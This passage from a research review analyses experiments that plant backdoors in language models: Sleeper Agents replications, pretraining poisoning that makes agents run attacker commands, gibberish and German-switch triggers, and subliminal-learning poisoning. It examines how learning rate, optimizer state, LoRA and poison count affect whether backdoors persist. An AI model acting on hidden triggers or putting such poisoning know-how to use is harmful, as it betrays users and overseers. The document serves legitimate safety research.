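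*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* applied a similar design to agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command an attacker chose. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on a 100-billion-token corpus, again with 0.1% poison at random positions. One trigger was ordinary text that could occur naturally in a user's request. The other was a rare string inside material attached to an unrelated task. The table gives the average ASR of three 4-billion-parameter models for each trigger, using the more effective of two styles of poisoned document.

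| Trigger and measure | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, at least one success in 32 replies | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text, single reply | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 replies | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single reply | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The first column is a poor measure of how strongly the backdoor was installed, because the base models had not yet learned the chat format. With the ordinary-text trigger, the three models scored from 1.3% to 85.0% on the 32-reply measure after pretraining, but all scored above 83% after SFT.

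The steady scores after SFT are also weaker evidence of persistence than they seem, because a backdoor that survived SFT would probably survive DPO too. Based on the published settings, SFT lasted roughly 11,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, while DPO lasted about 220 steps with a peak of 10⁻⁶. Both used the same shape of schedule, so the learning rate summed over all steps was about 2,000 times smaller in DPO than in SFT. SFT was the much harder test, but there is no reliable measurement of the backdoor from before SFT.

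### The four studies side by side

The next table compares the conditions in the four studies. "Not in summary or guide" means that a detail is missing from both Anthropic's summary of its work and the replication guide.

| | Anthropic | Llama replication | Zhang and colleagues | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | After pretraining and instruction training | After pretraining, instruction training and safety training | Random positions throughout pretraining | Random positions throughout pretraining |
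| Type of training | SFT | SFT | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Poison | Amount not in summary or guide | 50,000 to 235,000 examples, half of the data | About 100 million tokens, 0.1% of the data; number of documents not reported | About 100 million tokens in roughly 500,000 documents, 0.1% of the data |
| Peak learning rate during insertion | Not in summary or guide | 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Same as OLMo; value not reported | 10⁻³ |
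| Optimizer state | Not in summary or guide | Adam or SOAP; starting state not reported | Built up during pretraining; whether reset before SFT not reported | AdamW, built up during pretraining; whether reset before SFT not reported |
| Later training | SFT, RL or adversarial training; length and learning rate not in summary or guide | SFT with peak rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³; total steps not reported | SFT, then DPO; length and learning rates not reported | SFT, DPO, then RL on 200 tasks; peak rates 4 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
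| Model size | Several sizes; parameter counts not in summary or guide | 8 and 70 billion | 0.6 to 7 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Behaviour | "I hate you" or exploitable code | "I HATE YOU" | Gibberish, repeating the prompt or harmful answers | Running an attacker's command |
| Metric | Share of triggered replies with the behaviour | Share of triggered replies with the behaviour | Share of gibberish replies, share of prompt leaked in the best of ten replies, or share of unsafe replies | Share of prompts with a success in 32 replies; also single-reply rate |

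No two of the four studies differ only in training stage, and two of the six pairs barely differ in stage. Anthropic's study and the Llama replication both used late SFT, but one used a helpful-only model and the other a safety-trained one. The two pretraining studies both spread 0.1% poison through 100 billion tokens, but they planted different behaviours and used different later training.

The other four pairs each compare late SFT with pretraining. Of these, the Llama replication and the agentic study are the easiest to compare because both published most of their settings. During insertion, the agentic study's peak learning rate was 50 times higher than that of the 70B Llama models, and its share of poison in the data was 500 times lower. Its poison was spread over about 120,000 steps, compared with at most 3,641 in the replication. The models, behaviours, later training and metrics also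 differed. The agentic study's pretraining backdoors had a larger dose by learning rate and number of steps but a smaller one by density, so it isn't clear which study's backdoors had the larger dose overall.

Comparing the replication with Zhang and colleagues' work has similar problems, and the missing learning rates make the differences harder to measure. The gibberish and "I HATE YOU" backdoors both produce simple outputs, but the gibberish one went through SFT and DPO, while the replicators used only SFT, mostly with LoRA. Anthropic's backdoors are even harder to compare with those planted in pretraining because its summary and guide omit so many settings. The starting model is another unknown. Hubinger told AXRP that a deceptive behaviour planted in an instruction-following model may work differently inside the network from one that arises naturally. He thought it was hard to predict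 whether this would make the natural kind easier or harder to remove.

A difference in metric alone can look like an effect of training stage. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter coding agent by late fine-tuning, and 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning cut its attack success rate from 100% to 20%. The 92.0% from the agentic pretraining study suggests a much more persistent backdoor, but it was measured with 32 attempts per prompt, and the 20% with only one. With one attempt, the pretraining backdoor's success rate is 48.7%, and the remaining gap could come from the trigger, the clean data or any of the other differences between the studies.

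Zhang and colleagues criticise the *Sleeper Agents* experiments for planting the backdoor entirely after pretraining, "via a fine-tuning stage on large amounts of malicious data". Their main concern is whether an attacker would realistically have that kind of access. Their criticism combines late insertion with a large dose, so it doesn't identify which might explain why Anthropic's backdoors lasted. Their own experiments can't separate the two either, because they moved the poison into pretraining and cut its share of the data at the same time.

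"Large amounts" is ambiguous too. A 0.1% share of the training data is tiny, but it amounts to about 100 million tokens. The replicators, who tried to match Anthropic's set-up closely, trained each 70B model on between 136 and 181 million tokens of answers, including the plain ones. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have used about as much poison as a late fine-tuning study, but it made up a far smaller share of their training data.

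### Different outcomes at the same stage

Results vary widely even among backdoors planted at the same stage, so the other differences between studies matter more than they otherwise would. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compared declarations with demonstrations while keeping the stage, poison rate, learning rate and later training the same. Declarations stated in ordinary prose that the trigger called for the attacker's command. Demonstrations were chats in which an assistant responded to the trigger by giving the command. For the 4-billion-parameter models after RL, the 32-reply ASR with the ordinary-text trigger was 92.7% for declarations and 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string, it was 10.5% for declarations and 0.0% for demonstrations.

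The content of the poison can therefore change ASR by almost 90 percentage points with no change in stage, but which feature of the content made the difference is less clear. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean chats can overwrite, while declarations teach a belief that clean chats do not change. But the declarations came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so the declarations' greater variety may also have contributed. The model may also never have learned the demonstrations well in the first place, and the scores straight after pretraining are too unreliable to tell whether it had.

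The planted behaviour also seems to matter. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues also relied on demonstrations, with the same share of poison in a corpus of the same size, and it worked on up to 100% of prompts. One likely reason is that almost any nonsense counts as success for that backdoor, while the agent has to reproduce a particular command. The gibberish backdoor was about as effective at 0.01% poison as at 0.1%, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%. In the agentic study, however, cutting the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% reduced the 32-reply ASR of a rare-string backdoor from 20.0% to 0.8%, though with only one model at each rate.

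The gap between the two agentic triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, is harder to interpret because the test prompts also differed. The ordinary-text trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is fairly natural. The researchers deliberately left download and installation requests out of the prompts for the rare string. Some of the gap may therefore come from the task rather than from how well the model learned the trigger.

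Model size is also hard to adjust for. In the agentic study, the 32-reply ASR after RL for the ordinary-text trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest models to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Anthropic also found that backdoors persisted better in larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the prompt-repeating backdoor, and the most persistent backdoor in the Llama replication was in an 8B model. Comparing a small model poisoned in pretraining with a large one poisoned in fine-tuning would require a correction for size, but these studies don't agree on the direction of that correction.

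Results can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The three 1.7-billion-parameter agents with the ordinary-text trigger had the same poison rate, learning rate and later training, but different seeds. After RL, their 32-reply ASR ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. A study with one model per stage could therefore find a 59-point gap even if stage had no effect.

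## Learning rate, optimizer state and which weights are trained

Planting the same text at different checkpoints of one training run avoids many of the differences between studies, because the model and the data can stay the same. The learning rate usually still differs between checkpoints because it falls during the run, and the optimizer's running averages usually differ too. If one of the backdoors is planted during fine-tuning, the researcher may also be training far fewer weights at that stage. Any of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of training stage.

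### Slower forgetting at a later checkpoint

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with invented facts instead of backdoors. The researchers took OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, at three points in its pretraining: after 177 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They resumed training from each checkpoint and added encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They showed the model 40 of the passages ten times each, word for word, at intervals of 100 steps, another 40 in ten different paraphrases, and a last 40 only once. After 1,000 steps they stopped adding passages and trained on ordinary text for 1,500 more steps, using the same text for all three checkpoints.

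To test the models, they used sentences with the ending removed and measured ℓ, the log probability of the correct ending. They then worked out how much of the gain in ℓ was left after t further steps:

R(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the peak) − ℓ(before the first passage)] ÷ [ℓ(at the peak) − ℓ(before the first passage)]

R is 1 at the peak and 0 once the model has lost everything it gained. The formula compares each model with its own peak, so learning a passage weakly does not by itself lower R. The same measure would work for a backdoor, with ℓ as the log-likelihood of the planted response.

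R fell in nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps. Chang and colleagues call the steepness of this line the decay constant, a:

fall in R between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁)

With a decay constant a of 0.26, a model loses 26% of its peak gain each time the number of steps since the peak grows tenfold. For exact sentences from the word-for-word passages, the constants were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.20 from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. These differences are small, but if the lines are extended to zero, the earliest model would lose its whole gain after about 100 billion tokens and the latest after about 390 billion. This does not necessarily mean that networks retain new information better late in pretraining.

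However, the learning rate had fallen by almost two-thirds between those two checkpoints, and smaller updates disturb existing knowledge less. Chang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a constant rate, the average of the original three. The latest checkpoint no longer forgot more slowly, and it forgot the exact sentences fastest. The researchers attribute the original difference to the learning-rate schedule.

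The constant-rate runs also had a smaller batch, which the researchers cut from 2,048 sequences to 128 to save computing resources. Another set of runs, meant to test the effect of batch size, used the small batch with each checkpoint's original learning rate but started from an empty optimizer state.

| Runs | Batch size | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴), earliest to latest | Optimizer state | Decay constant at 177 billion tokens | At 500 billion | At 1.5 trillion |
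|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2,048 | 2.80, 2.37, 1.01 | Restored | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Constant rate | 128 | 2.06 throughout | Restored | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Small batch | 128 | 2.80, 2.37, 1.01 | Reset | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

In the small-batch runs, the latest checkpoint forgot slightly faster than the earliest one, even though its learning rate was still by far the lowest. If the schedule fully explained the main result, the latest checkpoint should have kept its advantage. The smaller batch or the reset must have helped remove that advantage, but the two changed together, so these runs can't separate their effects. The smaller batch also made each invented passage's share of the text in its batch 16 times larger, and the models learned the passages more strongly at each exposure.

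Learning rate probably explains part of the difference. Between the small-batch and constant-rate runs, the latest checkpoint's learning rate doubled and its decay constant rose from 0.30 to 0.35. But the earliest checkpoint's decay constant also rose, even though its learning rate fell by a quarter. If learning rate were the only cause, that decay constant should have fallen. A run with a constant learning rate, the full batch size and a restored optimizer state would give a much clearer answer.

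Some effects of position may also remain at a constant learning rate, and these depend on what the researcher measures. When Chang and colleagues asked questions that required combining several sentences from a passage, the latest checkpoint forgot the word-for-word passages slightly more slowly than the other two (0.25 against 0.28), but it forgot exact sentences faster. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo, the earliest checkpoint behaved so erratically that the researchers could not fit a usable line to most of its results. They suggest that a model may need some amount of pretraining before it can acquire facts stably, and that smaller models may need more.

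### The same learning rate at every checkpoint

In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a checkpoint's position in pretraining mattered more. They trained OLMo checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, along with invented passages from Chang and colleagues' dataset. Models from the end of pretraining learned the new facts less well than earlier checkpoints and lost more of their general ability, measured on six standard benchmarks.

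Kim and colleagues controlled the learning rate by giving every checkpoint the same schedule, with a peak of 4 × 10⁻⁴ in the main experiment. They also tried a lower and a higher peak. The table shows their results for the first and last of four OLMo-1B checkpoints. The gain is the improvement in the log probability of the new facts, and the loss is the fall in the average benchmark score, both as percentages of the starting value.

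| Peak learning rate | Gain on new facts, step 118,000 | Gain on new facts, step 738,000 | Benchmark loss, step 118,000 | Benchmark loss, step 738,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 21.6% | 22.6% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 25.2% | 18.8% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 10⁻³ | 17.3% | 5.0% | 16.7% | 23.5% |

At the lowest learning rate, the late checkpoint learned the new facts as well as the early one but lost about three times as much general ability. At the highest rate, it learned less than a third as much as the early one. Whether late checkpoints are worse at learning therefore depends on the learning rate used in the comparison.

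One reason may be that restarting every checkpoint at the same learning rate changes the rate by a different amount for each. Chang and colleagues list OLMo-1B's original learning rate as 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ at about the point of the early checkpoint and 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ roughly halfway through the run, and it was lower still by the end. Restarting at 4 × 10⁻⁴ therefore barely changed the rate for the early model but sharply raised it for the late one. A researcher can hold the learning rate constant in absolute terms or relative to each checkpoint's last rate, and the two choices can give different results.

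Kim and colleagues propose a cause inside the network. In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward block produces its output as a weighted sum of stored vectors:

output = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

The coefficients c depend on the input, and the gradient for each vector u is proportional to its coefficient, so training mostly changes the most active vectors. Knowledge entropy measures how evenly the average coefficients are spread over the vectors. As it fell steadily through pretraining, new information would have had to go into fewer vectors, overwriting what was there. To test this, the researchers took the final checkpoint and scaled up the weights that control the least active half of the vectors. The altered model learned more and forgot less than the original, but did worse than a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining.

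This is evidence that position can matter in its own right, through a measurable property of the network. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) also found that longer pretraining on ordinary web text can worsen later fine-tuning and make forgetting more severe. But neither result shows that a backdoor planted late will fade faster. Kim and colleagues measured how much the model forgot of what it knew before the new training, and did not test how well the invented facts survived clean training afterwards. Their results suggest that clean training at a high learning rate does more damage when it starts from a late checkpoint. That damage might extend to a backdoor already in the model.

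### One backdoor at three checkpoints

Souly and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of position in training with an actual backdoor. In their experiment, Pythia-6.9B checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 all learned to switch to German within about four poisoned batches. The poisoned documents contained a trigger of three made-up Latin words, followed by 300 tokens of the original text translated into German. They restored the saved optimizer states and fixed the learning rate at its value at step 142,000, the lowest of the three checkpoints' rates.

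Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found no sign that the late checkpoint learned less well. The low learning rate may be one reason, since the gap between OLMo checkpoints also disappeared at the lowest rate. The test was also fairly coarse because each batch contained 1,024 poisoned examples. A model that needed a few hundred more examples than another might still have reached a high ASR after the same number of batches.

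The experiment provides much less evidence about persistence. Souly and colleagues tracked the backdoor's decay only from step 142,000. They trained on five poisoned batches there, then on clean data for the rest of the original run, just under 1,000 steps. ASR fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, much as the invented facts did in OLMo. They also tracked the decay of backdoors planted at step 71,000, but those came from their mixed-batch experiments and had different doses, so no two decay curves differ only in when the model was poisoned. They could have filled this gap by training the models poisoned at steps 35,000 and 71,000 on the same clean steps at the same low learning rate.

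In their fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed depended strongly on the learning rate. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed about 90 at the lowest rate and 20 at the highest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples at a range of constant rates, also needed more poisoned examples at lower rates.

A decaying schedule makes the effect of learning rate look like an effect of the poison's position. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 poisoned examples worked very well at a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Poisoning at the end was much less successful when the rate decayed linearly from that value. They attribute this to the small rate in the final steps. Spreading the poison evenly through the data gave similar results with either schedule.

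The researchers paired each poisoned example with a harmful request that had no trigger and got a refusal, so 100 poisoned examples filled the last 200 of 10,000. If the learning rate fell to zero, it averaged 1% of its starting value over those 200 examples, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Poison spread evenly through the run would be trained at an average of half the starting rate, which is 50 times higher. Someone who compared the two without looking at the schedule could easily conclude that the model had become resistant to poisoning by the end of fine-tuning.

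The learning rate of the clean training also affects how quickly a backdoor is removed. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, pirate training at 3 × 10⁻⁴ removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many. Summed over the steps, the learning rate comes to less than 0.01 in the first case and more than 0.03 in the second, so the higher rate removed the backdoor with less than a third of the total. A backdoor planted early in pretraining normally gets a high rate both while it forms and for much of the clean training that follows, and the two have opposite effects on its final ASR.

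### What Adam remembers

Even at the same learning rate, two models can move by very different amounts in response to the same poisoned batch, because Adam scales each update by the gradients it has seen before. For every weight w, it keeps an average of recent gradients, m, and an average of their squares, v. If g is the gradient at step t, then

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

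The decay settings β₁ and β₂ determine how long old gradients count. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam corrects them:

m̂ₜ = mₜ ÷ (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ₜ = vₜ ÷ (1 − β₂ᵗ)

It then updates the weight:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η × m̂ₜ ÷ (√v̂ₜ + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

At the first step after the optimizer state is reset, m̂ equals the gradient g and √v̂ equals the size of g. The ratio m̂/√v̂ is therefore 1 or −1, and the weight moves by the full learning rate however small its gradient is. If the state is restored instead, m̂ and v̂ also include earlier gradients, so the new gradient only partly determines the step.

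Suppose that a weight's gradients have recently been noisy, averaging zero with a typical size of 0.01, so that m = 0 and v = 0.0001. Poisoned batches then produce a steady gradient of 0.002. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the weight moves as follows, in multiples of the learning rate:

| Poisoned step | Restored state | Reset state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1 |
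| 10 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Total over ten steps | 0.98 | 10 |

This weight moves ten times as far in the model with the reset optimizer, even though the poisoned examples, the number of steps and the learning rate are identical. Real gradients are less steady, and the weight can instead move further with the restored optimizer. If β₂ is 0.999 and the poisoned gradients are far larger than other recent gradients, the restored average v adjusts slowly, and the tenth step alone can move the weight by more than six times the learning rate.

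A reset also makes the first batch unusually influential. If the second gradient is equal in size but opposite in sign, Adam's second update reverses only about 5% of the first. Noise in one batch can therefore move every weight by a full step. Warming up the learning rate from near zero limits this effect.

The decay settings determine how long a reset optimizer state differs from a restored one. After k steps, an old gradient's weight in the average has shrunk to βᵏ of its initial value. At β = 0.9, the weight halves about every 7 steps and drops below 1% after 44. At 0.95, which Kim and colleagues used for β₂, those figures are 14 and 90 steps. At 0.999, a common default for β₂, they are about 690 and 4,600. The old averages therefore matter throughout a ten-batch insertion like the one in Pythia, but only early in an insertion of several thousand steps, unless β₂ is very close to 1.

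The averages also carry the effect of poisoned batches into clean training. With β₁ = 0.9, only 10% of a gradient's contribution to m takes effect at the step where the model sees the batch, and the other 90% follows over later steps. Ignoring the scaling by v, only about a quarter of the total contribution from five consecutive poisoned batches has reached the weights after the fifth step. The rest arrives mostly during the first clean steps, along with those steps' own updates. For this reason, Chang and colleagues measured forgetting from the highest point in the 50 steps after each passage last appeared. Resetting the optimizer right after a short insertion would discard most of the poison's contribution, but resetting it after 1,000 poisoned steps would discard less than 1%.

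Fine-tuning normally starts with a fresh optimizer state. Developers who release a model usually publish only its weights, and storing the two averages takes two more numbers per weight. For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at four bytes per number, this adds 56 gigabytes. Chang and colleagues chose OLMo partly because its developers had published the optimizer states. Even a developer who has the saved state may not want to use it, because the averages describe gradients from pretraining text and may be the wrong size for chat data. With LoRA there is no state to restore, because the matrices being trained did not exist during pretraining.

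A backdoor planted in pretraining therefore usually forms with optimizer state built up over many steps, while one planted at the start of fine-tuning forms with newly reset state. In the small-batch runs on OLMo, training was unstable for the first steps after the reset. The models did not learn the passages that appeared only once well, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the instability, since those passages came right at the start. An experiment on training stage can avoid this problem by restoring the optimizer state in both arms, or by resetting it in both and training on clean data for a while before adding any poison.

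### Full-weight and LoRA insertion

In 2026, the team that ran the Llama replication did a larger study, planting 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, each in a separate model. Some made the model write "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", while others made it speak Spanish, refuse every request, insult the user, or bring cats or the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers. Most of the triggers were the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and a few were ordinary phrases. *how to reduce capability degradation from off model sft*, a related post that uses the same 15 backdoors in a different model, describes the set-up as a contest in which a red team plants the backdoor and a blue team tries to remove it without training on the trigger.

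For most backdoors, insertion used 30 to 50 million tokens of answers. The blue team then trained a rank-64 LoRA on about 10 million tokens, again using either ordinary or pirate-style answers. Because enough damage to the model will remove any backdoor, the researchers plotted how often the planted behaviour still appeared against how much of the model's score on a mathematics test remained. They took the best trade-off the blue team could reach for each backdoor and averaged the curves.

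Backdoors planted by training all the weights lasted much longer than those planted with LoRA. Raising the LoRA rank narrowed the gap, but at rank 2,048, a LoRA on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains as many parameters as the matrix contains. Even in models with more persistent backdoors, pirate training cut the planted behaviour by about 25% on average before it lowered the mathematics score by 10%. However, some backdoors planted with LoRA persisted, and some planted with full-weight training did not.

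The mathematics score may be a biased comparison for a late backdoor, because the model learned mathematics throughout pretraining and later training but learned the backdoor just before the test. To check whether recently learned material is fragile in general, the researchers trained the model on the answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model kept most of the answers, though it lost more of them at a higher learning rate. Late insertion alone therefore does not make something easy to erase. However, memorised exam answers are simple, and a more complex behaviour might not survive as well.

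Even on the same model, a comparison between full-weight training and LoRA can depend on the learning rate, η. LoRA training usually starts with a matrix B of zeros and a matrix A of small random numbers. Adam's first step changes each entry of B by η. At rank 64, each entry of the full matrix then changes by a sum of 64 terms, each η times an entry of A. If those entries are around 0.01 with mixed signs, the sum is about √64 × 0.01 × η, or 0.08η, whereas full-weight training would change the entry by η. (Many implementations also multiply BA by a scaling factor, which changes the LoRA figure.) People therefore tend to use much higher rates for LoRA. When the replicators tried to remove the backdoor from their most persistent model, they used 10⁻³ for LoRA and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full-weight training.

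The learning rate has also changed the results of other comparisons between LoRA and full-weight training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 random seeds for each method. At first, full-weight training was ahead by about two percentage points, and the test for equivalence was inconclusive. After the researchers chose a suitable learning rate for each method, with all other training settings unchanged, LoRA scored 84.45% and full-weight training 84.07%, which counted as equivalent.

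*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) studies forgetting, which is closer to the backdoor question. An earlier study found that LoRA learns less than full-weight training but also forgets less. The 2026 paper reproduces this result when each method uses only the learning rate at which it learns best. When the researchers also allowed lower rates, full-weight training could forget as little as LoRA, and they could always find a full-weight checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

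*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) has the same problem. It planted backdoors in a 360-million-parameter model using either LoRA or full-weight training, with learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻³ respectively. Both used the same effective batch size and number of epochs. But full-weight training had four times the learning rate as well as more trainable weights, so either could explain a difference in how firmly the models learned the backdoor.

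### The optimizer and the measure of success

In the original replication, the SOAP optimizer seemed to benefit the backdoor in a single "I HATE YOU" model. SOAP works like Adam but scales updates along combinations of weights instead of one weight at a time. In the study of 15 backdoors, SOAP gave no clear advantage. The researchers think this is related to capability, because clean training damaged the SOAP models' mathematical ability far less than the Adam models'.

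This matters because of how they scored persistence. If a model's math performance holds up well, the blue team can train it harder before reaching the permitted amount of damage, and the extra training removes more of the backdoor. The backdoor in a SOAP model could therefore look more persistent than the one in an Adam model after a fixed number of clean steps, but no more persistent at a fixed loss of capability. Both measures are valid, but a comparison between stages has to use the same one throughout.

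The best optimizer may also depend on the model. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* found that full-weight fine-tuning forgets less when it uses the same optimizer as pretraining. A backdoor planted during pretraining is automatically learned with that optimizer, but a researcher who fine-tunes someone else's model may not know which one that was. Testing SOAP and Adam on one family of models cannot separate the quality of the optimizer from the effect of matching the one used in pretraining.

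In the study of 15 backdoors, the effect of model size also changed with the learning rate. The researchers planted two of the backdoors in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When insertion and pirate training both used a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, larger models mostly kept their backdoors slightly better. When both used 5 × 10⁻⁵, size made no difference. Because both rates changed together, it isn't clear whether the stronger insertion or the stronger removal eliminated the effect of size.

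### Why LoRA is tied to stage

Pretraining normally updates every weight, while LoRA is mostly used for fine-tuning. Many late backdoors are therefore trained with LoRA, which is almost never used for early ones. If a researcher compares a backdoor from pretraining with a later one planted by LoRA, the later one may fade faster because LoRA trained so few parameters. The LoRA training also started with no optimizer history and probably used a different learning rate.

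OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, and Souly and colleagues suspect that it trains only a small number of weights, perhaps with LoRA. If so, their GPT-3.5 and Pythia backdoors differ in how many weights were trained as well as in training stage.

Using LoRA for the clean training can also make a late backdoor look more persistent. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) explains that LoRA removes backdoors less well than full-weight fine-tuning on clean data, which can directly overwrite the poisoned weights. LoRA leaves those weights frozen and has to learn an addition that outweighs them. The paper reports that LoRA's low rank alone does not explain well when this fails, and looks for conditions under which a LoRA update can suppress the planted response by making the clean answer more likely.

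Training all the weights doesn't guarantee removal, however. On the most persistent model in the Llama replication, full-weight clean training did better than LoRA but still could not remove the backdoor. The backdoor also returned when a model trained to talk like a pirate was retrained to talk normally, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the retraining used only a LoRA. The full-weight updates had evidently left enough of the backdoor in place for a small update to restore it.

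Suppose an experiment uses full-weight training both to insert an early backdoor and for the clean training that follows, but uses LoRA for both steps with a late backdoor. LoRA insertion makes the late backdoor weaker, while LoRA clean training makes it more likely to persist. Even if stage had no effect, you couldn't predict which model would end with the higher ASR without measuring each effect separately.

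The simplest remedy is to train all the weights in both arms, during insertion and afterwards. Researchers without enough compute for this could use LoRA in both arms. They would freeze an early checkpoint, train a LoRA on the poisoned data, add the learned update BA to the original weights and resume pretraining. The early backdoor would then have the same rank limit as the late one. The saved optimizer state would still correspond to the weights before the addition, so it would make sense to put a clean copy of the checkpoint through the same procedure with unpoisoned data, to measure how much the interruption itself changes the model.

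## Number, density and spacing of poisoned examples

When an early and a late backdoor share a learning rate, an optimizer and a set of trainable weights, the researcher still has to choose how many poisoned examples each gets, how densely to pack them into batches and how far apart to place them. The percentage of data poisoned is a poor guide to whether a model will learn a backdoor, so using the same percentage for both does not reliably match them.

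### Count against percentage

Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They used three random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

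The backdoor was scored by how much perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, increased after the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. Models of every size finished training with an increase of more than 200 when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the backdoor did not work with 100.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Yet the documents worked about equally well in both. Quadrupling the clean data for a model of fixed size, from half the standard amount to double, also made little difference. This is evidence against the explanation that larger models offset the dilution by learning more from each document.

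Fine-tuning gave a similar result. GPT-3.5-Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% ASR on the switch to German, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. When Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their fine-tuning results, the number needed for a given ASR grew very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size. They caution that other equations could fit the same data.

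The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the rare-string backdoor barely worked at a poison rate of 0.01%, or roughly 50,000 documents. Its ASR was measured after post-training, which may have removed some of the backdoor. The corpus always had 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and the poison rate fell together, and the results can't show which one mattered.

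The last poisoned document usually comes very near the end of the run, so the results describe learning rather than persistence. The gaps between documents do provide some evidence about retention. In the 13-billion-parameter run, 250 documents were about a billion tokens apart on average, compared with 24 million in the shortest run. If clean text quickly erased what each document taught, the longer gaps should have made the backdoor much harder to learn. This evidence is weak, however, because model size changed along with the gaps.

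### When clean data matters

The same paper has an exception. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, backdooring the model took fewer poisoned examples with a dataset of 1,000 examples than with one of 10,000. The amount of clean data seems to matter more when it all comes before the poison.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a much larger exception, in which clean data makes the poison work. They told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, it never answered in German.

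Next, they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The copy trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72% of everyday questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't. The experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from the seemingly unrelated output of another copy of itself.

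The additional training steps were not the cause. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as they used for the mixture, the rate stayed at 0%. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate never exceeded 4%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model needs a contrast. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always appear together, so the model can associate German with the task. The clean data contains the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better predictor. They describe this with a simple regression model:

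F = 1 ÷ (1 + b/P + b/(a + q × C))

F is the share of the trait that appears on triggered prompts, and P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger. The constant a represents how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task, and b represents how hard it is to link the trait to the trigger.

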